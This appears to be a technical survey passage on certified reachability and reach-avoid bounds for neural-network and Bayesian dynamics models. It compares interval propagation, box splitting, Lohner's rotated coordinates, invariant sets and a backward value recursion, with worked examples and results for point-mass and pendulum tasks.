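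Dynamics models that predict the change in the state have this problem. Suppose the predicted change is −0.1x, so the next state is 0.9x. Bounding the change separately and adding it to the interval for the current state increases the radius from r to r + 0.1r = 1.1r. After 20 steps, the bound is 6.7 times as wide as the starting interval, although the true range has shrunk to 0.12 times its starting width. None of this growth comes from wrapping, because an interval in one state variable cannot tilt.

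The two effects are hard to tell apart inside a network, because each hidden layer receives a box instead of the tilted or bent set that the previous layer produced. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) also uses "wrapping effect" for this loss between layers. It describes the extra points in the box as combinations of neuron values that are "individually feasible but not jointly realizable".

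Replacing the activation functions with simpler functions also loosens the bounds. LBP replaces them with straight lines, but IBP does not replace them.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, compute exact multi-step sets for recurrent ReLU networks that represent both the system and its controller. The sets include on/off variables for ReLU units whose input can have either sign, so their description grows with every step. To limit its size, Zhang and Xu allow a fixed number of these variables and relax the remaining units, ranking units by the area of the triangle between the ReLU and its upper line. The result is exact when no units are relaxed, so an engineer can measure how much looseness the relaxation alone causes.

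The weight box adds width at every step, even when the starting state is known exactly. If the example starts at exactly (1, 0) and each weight can vary by 0.02, the recursion gives a radius of 13 after 20 steps and the corner rule gives 11. Most of this width comes from wrapping, which enlarges a small initial uncertainty. The true states at that step are all within 0.29 of zero.

Bounds also have to grow when the system itself diverges. If the factor in the example were 1.1 instead of 0.9, the true radius after 20 steps would be 6.7, and any smaller bound would be wrong. IBP would give 6,889. A weight box can contain diverging systems even when its centre is stable. With a factor of 0.98 and weights that vary by 0.02, one of the permitted matrices is 1.008 times the rotation. A sound bound for the whole box has to grow with that matrix, and only a smaller box can exclude the matrix.

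### Splitting the starting box

One classical remedy is to cut the starting box into smaller boxes and propagate each separately. Suppose the weights are exact and the starting box is cut into N × N smaller ones. Each small box still grows by a factor of 1.27 per step, but it starts with a radius of 1/N, and its centre follows a true trajectory. After 20 steps, the boxes together have a radius of about 0.12 + 124/N.

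To bring this down to twice the true radius, N must be 1,023, or just over a million boxes. With four state variables and the same number of pieces per side, there would be more than a trillion boxes. Longer horizons also require more boxes, since every two further steps roughly double the number of pieces needed per side.

Splitting the states does not narrow the weight intervals. Even from the exact state (1, 0), the limit of infinitely fine splitting around it, IBP gives a radius of 11. The weight box would also need splitting, and it has four dimensions here and often thousands in a network.

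Zhang and Yap study splitting for differential equations, where they require the final boxes to stay within a tolerance ε of the true set. Their algorithm divides the starting box until each piece meets the tolerance. In the worst case, the number of pieces is of the order of

(2w e^(μH) / ε)ⁿ

where w is the largest width of the starting box, H the time horizon, n the number of state variables and μ a bound on the rate at which nearby solutions separate. Halving the tolerance can therefore multiply the work by 2ⁿ. For stable systems μ can be negative, but for others the cost also grows exponentially with the horizon.

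Still, splitting produces a union of small boxes, which can follow a curved set in a way that a single convex set cannot. In one of Zhang and Yap's examples, the starting set is a line segment and the exact final set is an arc of a parabola. Any convex set that contains the arc also contains the straight line between its ends, and one point on that line is 0.62 away from the arc. Their algorithm used 213 boxes for a tolerance of 0.3, 2,389 for 0.1 and 46,421 for 0.02.

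They also reduce the computation by covering only the boundary of the starting box, which has one dimension fewer than the box itself. Different solutions of a differential equation never meet, so the boundary of the starting box becomes the boundary of the final set, and simpler boxes can fill the inside. This method does not directly apply to neural network dynamics models, because a network can map two different states to the same next state. A ReLU layer, for example, maps all negative inputs to zero, so an interior point of the starting box can end up on the boundary of the final set.

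### Turning the coordinates with the set

Rudolf Lohner's method, developed in the 1980s for differential equations, uses a single box whose axes can rotate. It writes the state as x = Qy, where y lies in an ordinary box and the columns of Q are perpendicular axes. After one linear step the state is WQy. A QR factorisation gives WQ = Q′R, where the columns of Q′ are the new perpendicular axes and R has only zeros below its diagonal. The radii along the new axes are |R| times the old radii.

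Because R is triangular, its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, so taking the absolute value of every entry leaves its spectral radius unchanged. Doing the same to W raised the spectral radius from 0.9 to 1.27.

In the rotation example, R is 0.9 times the identity matrix, so the turned box fits the true set exactly and its radius after 20 steps is 0.12. With weights that vary by 0.02, the radius is multiplied by 0.957 at each step and ends at 0.41, compared with 231 for fixed axes. The best possible bound is not much smaller than 0.41, because at least one matrix in the weight box reaches 0.23. Starting from exactly (1, 0), the final radius is 0.14, compared with 11 for fixed axes, and some weights move the state by 0.10 from the centre. Most of the remaining width therefore comes from the variation in the weights, and a change of coordinates should not remove it.

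A pure rotation is an easy case for the method. Nedialkov and Jackson (2001), in *Some Recent Advances in Validated Methods for IVP's for ODE's*, analyse general linear systems. If the eigenvalues all have different magnitudes, the spectral radius of |R| approaches that of the true system as the steps continue, so the method gets the long-run growth rate right. If the largest eigenvalues are a complex pair, as in Revol's filter and other systems that oscillate, the spectral radius of |R| may be larger than the true one, but not smaller. They nevertheless report that the method's error is normally not much larger than that of an ordinary numerical solution.

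Revol's own experiments were less favourable. They used contracting systems with 10 and 100 variables for which plain boxes diverge. With 10 variables, Lohner's method also diverged after about 30 to 40 steps. Affine arithmetic, which keeps every quantity as a linear function of the initial uncertainties, stayed bounded but took about 8 seconds, compared with 0.02 for Lohner's method. With 100 variables, affine arithmetic took over 70 seconds and eventually diverged. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) applies a related idea to neural networks, using a linear function of the initial uncertainty plus an interval for the remainder.

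For a nonlinear model, Lohner's method requires an interval for every partial derivative of the next state over the whole current box. These intervals act like extra uncertainty in the weights. A large box makes them wide, because the slope of tanh ranges from 0.27 to 1 for inputs between −1.27 and 1.27, and the slope of a ReLU is either 0 or 1. Turning the axes then helps less. Splitting the box makes turning more effective, because smaller boxes give narrower intervals for tanh and leave fewer ReLU units whose slope is undetermined.

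Zhang and Yap combined them on a pure rotation with a tolerance of 0.02. When their algorithm stepped with fixed axes, it needed more and more boxes to stay within the tolerance as the square turned, although the square never grew. With Lohner's method for the individual steps, it used 85 boxes at each of the nine moments they checked during a full turn.

### Growth measured on nonlinear systems

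Zhang and Yap also compared four solvers on eight nonlinear differential equations. The equations were known exactly, with no weight uncertainty, so the results show only how the different ways of propagating a set behave. One solver used fixed axes. Two established programs, VNODE-LP and CAPD, used versions of Lohner's method. The fourth was Zhang and Yap's own splitting algorithm, and the table gives the other solvers' widths as multiples of its width. "Failed" means that a program stopped without a valid result or ran for more than 30 minutes.

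| System | Time horizon | Fixed axes | VNODE-LP | CAPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rössler | 1 | 1.72 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| Rössler | 4 | 293 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| Lorenz | 1 | 5,693 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| Lorenz | 4 | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Predator and prey | 2 | 6.66 | 2.26 | 2.12 |
| Predator and prey | 4 | Failed | 8.07 | 8.35 |
| Predator and prey | 5.5 | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Quadratic | 1 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
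| Quadratic | 4 | 3.71 | 156 | 44.8 |

The Rössler system resembles the rotation example. When the horizon was made four times as long, the excess from fixed axes rose from 72% to a factor of almost 300, while the bounds from Lohner's method stayed within 4% of the splitting algorithm's. The starting box had a radius of 0.1 in each coordinate, and after four time units the splitting algorithm's box had a largest radius of only 0.23.

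In the predator and prey model, some of the growth comes from the system itself. Even the splitting algorithm's box grew from a radius of 0.02 at time 2 to 0.40 at time 4 and 0.67 at time 5.5. The other solvers added their own overestimation to this until they could not continue. The splitting algorithm completed all three runs, the longest in 3.4 seconds, or 1.2 seconds when it covered only the boundary. But these systems have only two or three variables, and the number of boxes could rise steeply even with so few. For the Van der Pol oscillator, which also has two variables, the algorithm needed 10 starting boxes to reach time 2 and 56 to reach time 4.

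For the quadratic system x′ = y, y′ = x², both versions of Lohner's method gave boxes more than ten times as wide as those from fixed axes by time 4, although they usually give narrower ones. A likely reason is that turned axes follow only the linear part of the motion, while this system also bends the set.

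## Weights drawn once, redrawn at every step, or confined to a box

A prediction many steps ahead uses the network's weights at every step, and these weights can be drawn from the posterior once for the whole trajectory or redrawn at each step. The two models give the same probabilities for the first step but different ones from the second step onwards, so a bound that is sound for one can be false for the other.

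### Two models from one posterior

With a single draw, the same weight vector w governs every step. Leaving out the actions, the density of the state after two steps is

p(x(2) | x(0)) = ∫ [ ∫ N(x(2); f(x(1); w), σ²I) N(x(1); f(x(0); w), σ²I) dx(1) ] p(w | D) dw

The average over the posterior comes last, after both steps. With redrawn weights, each of the two steps has its own average.

Wicker and colleagues state in a remark in their 2023 reach-avoid paper that they redraw the weights at every step. *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of that work, defines the transition probabilities in the same way.

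Their method depends on redrawing the weights at every step. This makes the state a Markov process, so the distribution of the next state depends only on the present state and action. A backward recursion can then start from the goal and ignore how the system reached each state. With a single draw, earlier states also help predict the next one, because they carry information about w. For example, if a coasting cart slows by 20% in one step, it will probably slow by about 20% in the next.

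Adding the weights to the state would restore the Markov property, but a space with thousands of extra dimensions is too large to divide into cells. Since the process is Markov once w is known, another option is to bound the probability separately for each weight vector or small weight box, then average the bounds over the posterior. This suits an HMC posterior, but it requires repeating the whole multi-step calculation for every sampled weight vector.

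### A factor of 0.9 or 1.1

A simple example is the system x(k+1) = w x(k) with x(0) = 1 and no noise, where w is 0.9 or 1.1 with equal probability. The table compares the two models at step 10.

| Quantity at step 10 | Redrawn weights | Single draw |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that x is between 0.5 and 2 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Probability that x is above 2.5 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Mean of x | 1.00 | 1.47 |

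With a single draw, the state can end only at 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35 or 1.1¹⁰ = 2.59. When the weight is redrawn at every step, high and low factors mostly cancel. The state then ends outside the range from 0.5 to 2 only if at least nine of the ten draws are the same, which happens in 22 of the 1,024 equally likely sequences. It exceeds 2.5 only if all ten draws are 1.1.

The reach-avoid probability for weights drawn once does not bound the probability for weights redrawn at every step, or vice versa. Suppose only the range from 0.5 to 2 is safe. The probability of staying safe at all ten steps is 0.97 with redrawn weights and zero with a single draw, so a lower bound of 0.95 is sound for redrawn weights but far too high for a single draw. If the goal is instead to exceed 2.5 by step 10, a lower bound of 0.4 is sound for a single draw but false for redrawn weights.

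### How researchers choose when they simulate

The same choice arises when researchers simulate trajectories without seeking guarantees. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) represent uncertainty about the dynamics with an ensemble of five networks, each trained on its own random resample of the data, and simulate 20 trajectories for each candidate sequence of actions. The TS1 variant of their method picks a network at random for each trajectory at every step, while the TS∞ variant uses one network for each entire trajectory.

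Their argument for TS∞ is that the true dynamics function does not change over time. TS∞ also separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Variance among trajectories that share a network comes from noise, and variance between the networks' average trajectories comes from uncertainty about the dynamics. The advantage of TS1 is that differences between networks cannot compound, which limits how far the trajectories split into separate groups. In the example above, TS∞ would give one group at 0.35 and another at 2.59, while TS1 would leave most trajectories between 0.5 and 2.

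In tests on four simulated control tasks, Chua and colleagues found that the type of model affected performance much more than the way they propagated uncertainty. However, they measured reward, and their controller replanned from the observed state after every step. Frequent replanning may hide errors in the long-range probabilities, but later observations can't correct a guarantee calculated before the system starts.

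Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, argue against redrawing because it treats an unknown constant as noise. One of their examples is x(k+1) = 0.95x(k) + θ plus noise, where θ is an unknown offset. In 20,000 simulated trajectories, redrawing θ at every step gave a much smaller spread than keeping it constant. It follows from the equation that after ten steps, a constant θ adds to x a standard deviation 8.0 times θ's own, compared with 2.6 times for a redrawn θ. In the long run the multiples are 20 and 3.2.

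Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022), in *The Past Does Matter*, likewise conclude that earlier work on Gaussian processes wrongly assumed that successive predicted states are independent. More recent work often samples whole functions. In *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025), the controller draws a finite number of dynamics functions from the posterior and plans actions that satisfy the constraints under every sampled function.

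Practice with BNNs is less consistent. Wicker and colleagues describe redrawing as common and cite *Learning and Policy Search in Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Bayesian Neural Networks* by Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2016). Depeweg and colleagues first write the expected cost of a policy with a separate average over the weights at each step, but in the next line of the derivation they average only once, over whole trajectories. The two expressions are not equal in general, as the means of 1.00 and 1.47 in the table show. Their algorithm follows the second version, drawing one weight vector for each simulated trajectory and keeping it to the end.

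Gal, McAllister and Rasmussen, in *Improving PILCO with Bayesian Neural Network Dynamics Models*, also keep one draw of the weights per trajectory, because PILCO, an earlier method based on Gaussian processes, ignores the correlation between steps and so underestimates later uncertainty. But after each step their algorithm fits a Gaussian to the simulated states and replaces them with new states drawn from it. A trajectory's new state is then unrelated to the weights that produced the old one, so most of the correlation is lost. Gal and colleagues nevertheless found the Gaussian fit crucial for learning a good policy.

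A single draw of the weights is the more natural model for a cart with an unknown but constant load. Redrawn weights would suit a load that changed at random at every step. A guarantee for redrawn weights is sound for that model, but an engineer cannot apply it unchanged to the cart with a constant load.

### What a weight box can guarantee

The models with weights drawn once and weights redrawn at every step are easier to reconcile when the guarantee concerns a set of trajectories instead of a probability. A single draw from a weight box gives the same trajectory as redrawing the same weights at every step. Interval propagation that allows any weights in the box at every step therefore covers both models, but its bounds can be much looser for a single draw.

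Suppose a system follows x(k+1) = −x(k) + w, starting from zero, with w between −1 and 1. Negating the state leaves the radius of its box unchanged, and adding w increases the radius by 1 at every step, so after ten steps the box runs from −10 to 10. This box is exact if w is redrawn at every step, because draws that alternate between −1 and 1 push the state one unit further from zero each time. If w is drawn only once, the state alternates between 0 and w, so it stays between −1 and 1 and is exactly zero at step 10. Redrawing therefore increases the spread here, whereas it reduced the spread in the examples of Hewing and colleagues.

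Splitting the weight box tightens the bound when the weights are drawn once. If the engineer divides the range of w into ten equal pieces and propagates each separately, the box radius grows by only 0.1 per step, and at step 10 all ten state boxes run from −1 to 1. These bounds are not valid when the weights are redrawn at every step, because the next draw may come from a different piece.

The probabilities need separate calculations as well. Suppose interval propagation proves that the system stays safe for 50 steps as long as the weights stay in a box that holds 95% of the posterior. With a single draw, the probability of safety is at least 0.95. With redrawn weights, this proof applies only if all 50 draws fall in the box, which has probability

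0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077

To raise the bound to 0.95, the box would have to hold 99.9% of the posterior. For 1,000 independent Gaussian weights, each interval would have to widen from just over 4 to about 4.9 standard deviations either side of the mean, which also makes the propagated bounds looser. The backward recursion of Wicker and colleagues also multiplies probabilities from step to step, although it does not need one box for the whole trajectory.

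### Truncated posteriors and invariant sets

Lechner and colleagues avoid the loss from repeated draws by having the controller reject every draw outside the box. With this truncated posterior, the guarantee applies at every step, however often the controller redraws.

To prove a box safe for an unlimited time, they look for an invariant set, a set of states that the system cannot leave. It must meet three conditions:

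- It contains every possible starting state.
- From any state in the set, and with any weights in the box, the next state is also in the set.
- It contains no unsafe state.

The first two conditions keep the system in the set at every step, and the third makes the set safe. For x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + w with w between −1 and 1, the interval from −2 to 2 is invariant, because the largest next state is 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2.

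The proof involves only one step, so looseness cannot build up over the horizon. For example, the boxes for the shrinking rotation with weights that vary by 0.02 reached a radius of 231 after 20 steps, but every step brings the state at least 6% closer to zero. A disc of radius 1.42 around zero is therefore invariant, and it contains the whole starting square.

An invariant set of this kind has to hold when the weights are redrawn at every step, so it may not exist even if the system is safe for every fixed draw. For example, the state of x(k+1) = −x(k) + w stays within 1 of zero if w is drawn once, but can move arbitrarily far from zero if w is redrawn at every step. The system therefore has no bounded invariant set for the whole weight box.

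### Learning the set and checking it

Lechner and colleagues represent the invariant set with a second neural network, g, whose weights are ordinary numbers. A state x belongs to the set if g(x) is at least zero. They first train g to give positive values at sampled starting states and negative values at sampled unsafe states. In an optional step they call bootstrapping, they add random states from elsewhere, labelled by whether simulated trajectories from them become unsafe.

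A solver then searches for a counterexample, such as a state inside the set and a next state outside it that some weights in the box can produce. If it finds one, the algorithm adds the pair to the training data, trains g again and repeats the search. If the solver proves that none of the three conditions has a counterexample, the set is invariant. The algorithm starts with a narrow weight box and widens it until the search fails or runs out of time.

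The solver needs equations or inequalities that describe every network in the weight box. Suppose a hidden layer has outputs z, the next layer's weights and biases have means M and m, and each may differ from its mean by up to ε. The inputs y to the next layer's activation functions then satisfy

(M − ε)z + (m − ε) ≤ y ≤ (M + ε)z + (m + ε)

where ε applies to every entry. This works because ReLU outputs are never negative, so the smallest weights always give the smallest products. The network's own inputs can have either sign, so the encoding splits each into a positive and a negative part. A variable that must be 0 or 1 records whether each ReLU unit is active.

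Lechner and colleagues prove that this description is exact, meaning that for every y the inequalities allow, the box contains weights that produce it. The description keeps z as a variable, which preserves the relations between the hidden units that IBP would lose by replacing z with a box. The disadvantage is the amount of computation, because the number of combinations of active and inactive units can double with each additional unit.

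Lechner and colleagues suggested moving the checks into the training of g to reduce this computation. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, do this for barrier certificates, functions that separate the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones. Their training loss uses sets of states instead of individual samples, and a loss of zero is a proof of safety. They report that the method scales well with the number of state variables.

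### How much of the posterior remains

Lechner and colleagues tested their method on three simulated systems. The first was an unstable linear system with two variables, which the controller had to keep near zero. The second was a pendulum that started within 30 degrees of vertical, which the controller had to keep upright. The third was a collision-avoidance task with three variables, in which the controller moved a vehicle up or down to avoid an approaching intruder. Each controller had 16 hidden units. For each system, Lechner and colleagues trained one version with Bayesian weights in both layers and one with Bayesian weights only in the output layer.

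The table gives the widest weight box they proved safe with bootstrapping, in standard deviations either side of the mean. The last column follows from the network sizes if the weights and biases have independent Gaussian posteriors.

| System | Bayesian layers | Widest safe box | Time | Share of posterior in the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Output only | 2 | 760 s | 45% |
| Linear | Both | 0.5 | 96 s | 8 × 10⁻²⁸ |
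| Pendulum | Output only | 2 | 40 s | 45% |
| Pendulum | Both | 1.5 | 877 s | 0.009% |
| Collision avoidance | Output only | 2 | 154 s | 9% |
| Collision avoidance | Both | 1.5 | 225 s | 0.000007% |

Without training on the counterexamples, the method succeeded in only one of the six cases, with a box of 0.2 standard deviations. Bootstrapping mattered most for collision avoidance, where the search failed without it.

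When both layers are Bayesian, the safe boxes contain little of the posterior probability, even though these networks have at most 115 weights and biases. For the pendulum, sampling whole weight vectors would mean rejecting about 11,000 for every one kept. If the weights are independent, each can be drawn quickly from its own truncated distribution instead. The main problem is that the truncated distribution has much less uncertainty than the posterior. Truncating at half a standard deviation, as in the linear system, reduces each weight's spread to 28% of its original value.

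The algorithm returns "unsafe" when it runs out of time, but a different invariant set might still exist, so this result does not prove that the weight box is unsafe. Lechner and colleagues list a method for proving that as future work, along with weight sets of other shapes.

### Why truncation is harder to justify for a dynamics model

In these experiments the BNN is the controller, so the software that draws the weights can enforce the truncation. But truncating the posterior of a dynamics model only changes a belief about the physical system, so the friction of a real cart may still correspond to weights outside the box.

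An invariant set can still give a useful guarantee for a dynamics model without noise. Suppose the set is invariant for every weight vector in a box that contains 95% of the original posterior probability. If the weights are drawn once, the model stays safe forever with probability at least 0.95, even without truncating the posterior to the box. If they are redrawn at every step without truncation, the same argument gives a lower bound that falls towards zero as the horizon grows.

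Gaussian noise adds a further difficulty. At every step it gives the system some chance of leaving any bounded set, and over unlimited time the system is certain to leave. Wicker and colleagues identify three main limits of the approach used by Lechner and colleagues: it assumes dynamics without noise, requires a posterior with a single peak, and proves only that the system avoids unsafe states. A cart could satisfy that guarantee without ever reaching its loading bay.

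## A point mass steered around obstacles: bounding backwards from the goal

In work published in 2021 and extended in 2023, Wicker and colleagues bound the probability that a noisy system reaches its goal safely. Their method starts from the goal at the last time step and moves back one step at a time. At each step it computes a lower bound for every part of the state space, so interval propagation never has to cover more than one step. Most of their 2023 experiments concern a point mass that a policy steers around obstacles.

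### The value function

Let G be the goal region and S the safe region outside it. All other states are unsafe. The value function V_k(x) is the probability that a system in state x at step k enters G by step N, the end of the horizon, without first entering an unsafe state. At step N no time is left, so V_N(x) is 1 inside the goal and 0 everywhere else. For earlier steps,

V_k(x) = 1 if x is in G
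V_k(x) = ∫ V_{k+1}(x′) p(x′ | x, π_k(x), D) dx′ if x is in S
V_k(x) = 0 if x is unsafe

The middle line averages the value at the next step over all the states the model may predict. The density p already averages over the posterior, because the method redraws the weights at every step. Wicker and colleagues prove by induction that V_0(x) is exactly the reach-avoid probability from x.

The recursion has no closed form for a BNN and would have to be computed at infinitely many states. Wicker and colleagues therefore replace V with a lower bound K that has one value for each cell of a grid over S and G.

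### Cells, bands and the noise cut-off

K_k(q) is a lower bound on V_k(x) for every state x in the cell q. At step N it is 1 for cells inside the goal and 0 for the rest. To compute K_k(q), the method sorts the network's possible weights by the K_{k+1} values of the cells they send q to.

Thresholds 0 = v_0 ≤ v_1 ≤ … ≤ v_p = 1 divide the possible values of K_{k+1} into bands. A weight vector belongs to the set H_i if it sends every state in q, under every noise value up to a cut-off, to a cell whose K_{k+1} lies between v_{i−1} and v_i. For a safe cell, the bound is

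K_k(q) = ηⁿ [ v_0 P(H_1) + v_1 P(H_2) + … + v_{p−1} P(H_p) ]

where P(H_i) is the posterior probability of the set, n is the number of state variables and η is the probability that the noise in one coordinate stays within the cut-off. Each band counts at its lower end, because the recursion has proved no more than that for all the cells in the band. A formula in the 2023 paper for finding the best policy has the upper end v_i instead. This is presumably a slip, since the upper end would not give a sound bound.

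The cut-off is necessary because Gaussian noise is unbounded. Wicker and colleagues set η to 0.99, which puts the cut-off at 2.58 standard deviations either side of zero. With four state variables and independent noise, the noise in all four coordinates stays within these limits with probability 0.99⁴, or about 0.96. The method counts the other 4% as failure, even if most of that noise would do no harm.

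K is sound because each approximation used to compute it can only lower the result. Suppose K_{k+1} never exceeds V_{k+1}. Since V is never negative, leaving out the noise beyond the cut-off cannot raise the average. Replacing V by its lowest value over the remaining noise, leaving out the weights that belong to no band, and counting each band at its lower end cannot raise it either. K_k therefore never exceeds V_k, and the same argument applies at each earlier step back to step 0.

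### The algorithm

The published algorithm uses two bands, from 0 to v_1 and from v_1 to 1. The lower band counts for nothing, so the algorithm only has to measure the upper one. It proceeds as follows:

1. Set K to 1 for the cells inside the goal at every step, and to 0 for all other cells.
2. Go back through the steps from N − 1 to 0. At each step, visit every cell q outside the goal.
3. Set v_1 to the highest value of K_{k+1} among the cells within a chosen distance of q.
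4. Start an empty list of accepted weight boxes.
5. Draw a weight vector from the posterior and extend it by a chosen margin in each direction to form a weight box.
6. Propagate the cell, the actions that the policy takes in it and the weight box through the network, then widen the output box by the noise cut-off.
7. Look up K_{k+1} in every cell that the output box touches. If the lowest value is at least v_1, add the weight box to the list.
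8. Repeat the draw, the propagation and the test a fixed number of times, then remove any overlaps between the accepted boxes and add up their posterior probability.
9. Set K_k(q) to v_1 × ηⁿ × this total.

If part of an output box lies in an unsafe region, the lowest value is 0 and the weight box fails. A policy stored as a table can have a single action for each cell. If the policy is a neural network, its action varies within the cell, so the algorithm first propagates bounds through the policy to get a box of actions. With an HMC posterior, the total in the last step is again the share of sampled weight vectors that pass.

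The result is sound for any v_1, but a poor choice can make it useless. If v_1 is higher than the value of any cell the system can reach in one step, no weight box passes and K is 0. If v_1 is too low, many boxes pass but each adds little to K.

### Three cells in a row

Suppose cells A and B lie in a row in front of the goal. The system has four state variables, so the noise factor is 0.96. Weights in boxes that hold 0.9 of the posterior take all of B into the goal, and weights in boxes that also hold 0.9 of the posterior take all of A into B. The remaining weights fail the test.

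With one step left, B has a bound of 1 × 0.96 × 0.9 = 0.864, while A cannot reach the goal in time. With two steps left, A can reach B with one step remaining, so A's bound is 0.864 × 0.96 × 0.9, or about 0.746.

| Steps left | A | B | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.864 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.746 | 0.864 | 1 |

A's bound of 0.746 in the table depends on the threshold v_1, which is 0.864 when the search for it covers only A and B. If the search also covers the goal, v_1 is 1, none of A's weight boxes reach a cell with a value that high, and A's bound drops to 0.

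B can gain from a further band. Suppose boxes with another 0.08 of the posterior send some states in B to the goal and leave the others in B. With v_1 = 1, the algorithm gives these boxes no credit. A band from 0.8 to 1 would include them, because both B and the goal have values of at least 0.8, and with two steps left B's bound would rise to

0.96 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.8) = 0.925

Counting the extra boxes at the band's upper end would give 0.941, which is too high. With these weights, the system may end up in B, where the recursion has proved only 0.864, so the highest justified value is 0.930. More bands do not always help, because under the definition of H_i, an output box that touches cells from two different bands belongs to neither, and its weights add nothing to the bound.

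The losses multiply with distance from the goal. The next table extends the row of cells, first with every weight accepted and then with 90% accepted at each step.

| Steps from the goal | All weights accepted | 90% accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.864 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.746 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.05 |

The noise cut-off alone limits the probability bound for a cell 17 steps from the goal to about 0.5, even if the true probability is 1. Setting η to 0.999 would raise the noise factor to 0.996 per step and the limit at 20 steps to 0.92. But it would also raise the cut-off from 2.58 to 3.29 standard deviations, so every output box would be wider and more of them would touch a bad cell.

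### What restarting from cells changes

The backward recursion uses each output box only to look up values of K, then discards it. Every propagation starts from a cell of the original size, so excess width does not carry over. For the shrinking rotation, a cell 0.1 wide has an output box 0.127 wide at every step, whereas forward propagation multiplied the width by 1.27 each time.

The looseness now lowers the probability that can be guaranteed, because an output box that is too wide touches more cells and the bound depends on the worst of them. The recursion also discards the system's position within a cell, so in effect it assumes that the system may move to the worst point of its cell before every step.

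This can make the bound much too low, even without noise or uncertain weights. Suppose a cart moves exactly 5 centimetres towards its goal at every step, and the cells are 10 centimetres wide. In the cell next to the goal, states in the front half reach the goal in one step, while those in the back half stay in the cell, so the cell's bound with one step left is 0. With two steps left, every state in the cell reaches the goal, but the output box still overlaps the cell itself, whose bound with one step left is 0. The bound therefore stays at 0 however long the horizon is. If the cells were 5 centimetres wide, the bound would be 1.

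Smaller cells increase the cost. With m divisions for each of n state variables, a horizon of N steps requires

N × mⁿ

evaluations, one for each cell at each step. An evaluation covers all the sampled weight boxes, and each interval propagation costs about as much as four ordinary passes through the network. For four state variables, halving the width of the cells multiplies the work by 16.

The computation grows only in proportion to the horizon, though, because the grid stays the same, whereas the rotation example required splitting the starting box into more pieces as the horizon grew. A single backward run also gives a bound for every starting cell.

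### Three obstacle layouts

The point mass moves in a plane. Its state consists of two positions and two velocities, and the policy applies a force between −1 and 1 in each direction. With the published constants, the motion in each direction follows

next position = position + 0.35 × velocity
next velocity = 0.93 × velocity + 0.07 × force

Wicker and colleagues have the BNN learn the motion from data, without giving it these equations. They begin with random states and actions, then alternate between running the current policy, retraining the BNN on the new data and improving the policy. The reward favours movement towards the goal and penalises closeness to obstacles. The BNN has one hidden layer of 50 sigmoid units, and its posterior is a list of 500 weight vectors from HMC, or 250 for the hardest layout.

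In layout v1, one obstacle stands directly between the starting point and the goal. Layout v2 adds two obstacles that block one side. The third layout, Zigzag, has five interleaved triangles that the point mass must weave between. The policy for v1 and v2 is a table of 35 × 35 positions and 5 × 5 velocities, or 30,625 entries. The table for Zigzag has 5,625 entries.

The cells are 0.02 wide in position and 0.08 wide in velocity. Even with the exact equations, the states in one cell spread over 0.02 + 0.35 × 0.08 = 0.048 along each position axis after one step. They always touch at least three cells along each of these axes, even before the method adds any width for noise or uncertain weights.

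Certifying one policy over 50 steps took about 6 hours on 90 logical processor cores, while training the BNN and the policy took about 10 minutes. If the certification used one cell for each of the 30,625 table entries, it performed about 1.5 million evaluations, each taking a little over one core-second. Halving the cell width in every variable would increase the certification time to about four days.

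The table gives the results for the learned policies. Simulated success is the share of 500 simulated trajectories that reached the goal safely. Coverage is the share of cells with a bound above zero.

| Layout | Simulated success | Coverage | Average lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 0.789 | 0.639 | 0.212 |
| v2 | 0.805 | 0.484 | 0.192 |
| Zigzag | 0.815 | 0.193 | 0.189 |

The three averages are similar, but dividing each by its coverage gives an average over the covered cells of 0.33 in v1, 0.40 in v2 and 0.98 in Zigzag. In Zigzag, the method therefore proves a lower bound close to 1 for most of the covered cells, which are a fifth of the total, and a lower bound of 0 for the rest. The 0.98 average is higher than 0.96, the most that the noise factor should allow for any cell outside the goal. Either much of the covered region in Zigzag is the goal itself, or the published figures leave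 out the noise factor.

These averages do not directly measure how loose the bounds are, because they include every cell, while the simulations begin at the point mass's starting position. Many cells probably have a low true probability of success. At a speed of 0.5, for example, the point mass needs six steps of full braking to stop and travels about 0.55, or 27 position cells, as it does so. If it is heading straight for an obstacle closer than that, it can succeed only by steering around it. The policy may also be poor in places that the point mass never visited during learning.

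The policies behind these low averages learned to maximise reward. Wicker and colleagues obtained much higher bounds with policies chosen to maximise the bound, so the averages don't show what the method can do with a suitable policy.

### Simulated and certified results for the same states

The 2021 experiments allow a fairer comparison because Wicker and colleagues averaged the lower bound only over the cells in which the simulated trajectories began. They tested the point mass, which they call a puck, on a task without obstacles; a car with three state variables in a zigzag course; and a hovercraft that also had to control its altitude. They used 100 simulated trajectories for each estimate.

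| System | Simulated success | Average lower bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puck | 0.738 | 0.444 | 0.294 |
| Car | 1.00 | 0.786 | 0.214 |
| Hovercraft | 1.00 | 0.668 | 0.332 |

Random variation in the simulations explains little of the gap for the car and the hovercraft. If all 100 trajectories succeed, the true probability is very likely above 0.97, so most of the gap must come from looseness in the bound. The starting cells were also close to the goal. The gap is likely to be wider from cells further away, because the losses multiply over more steps.

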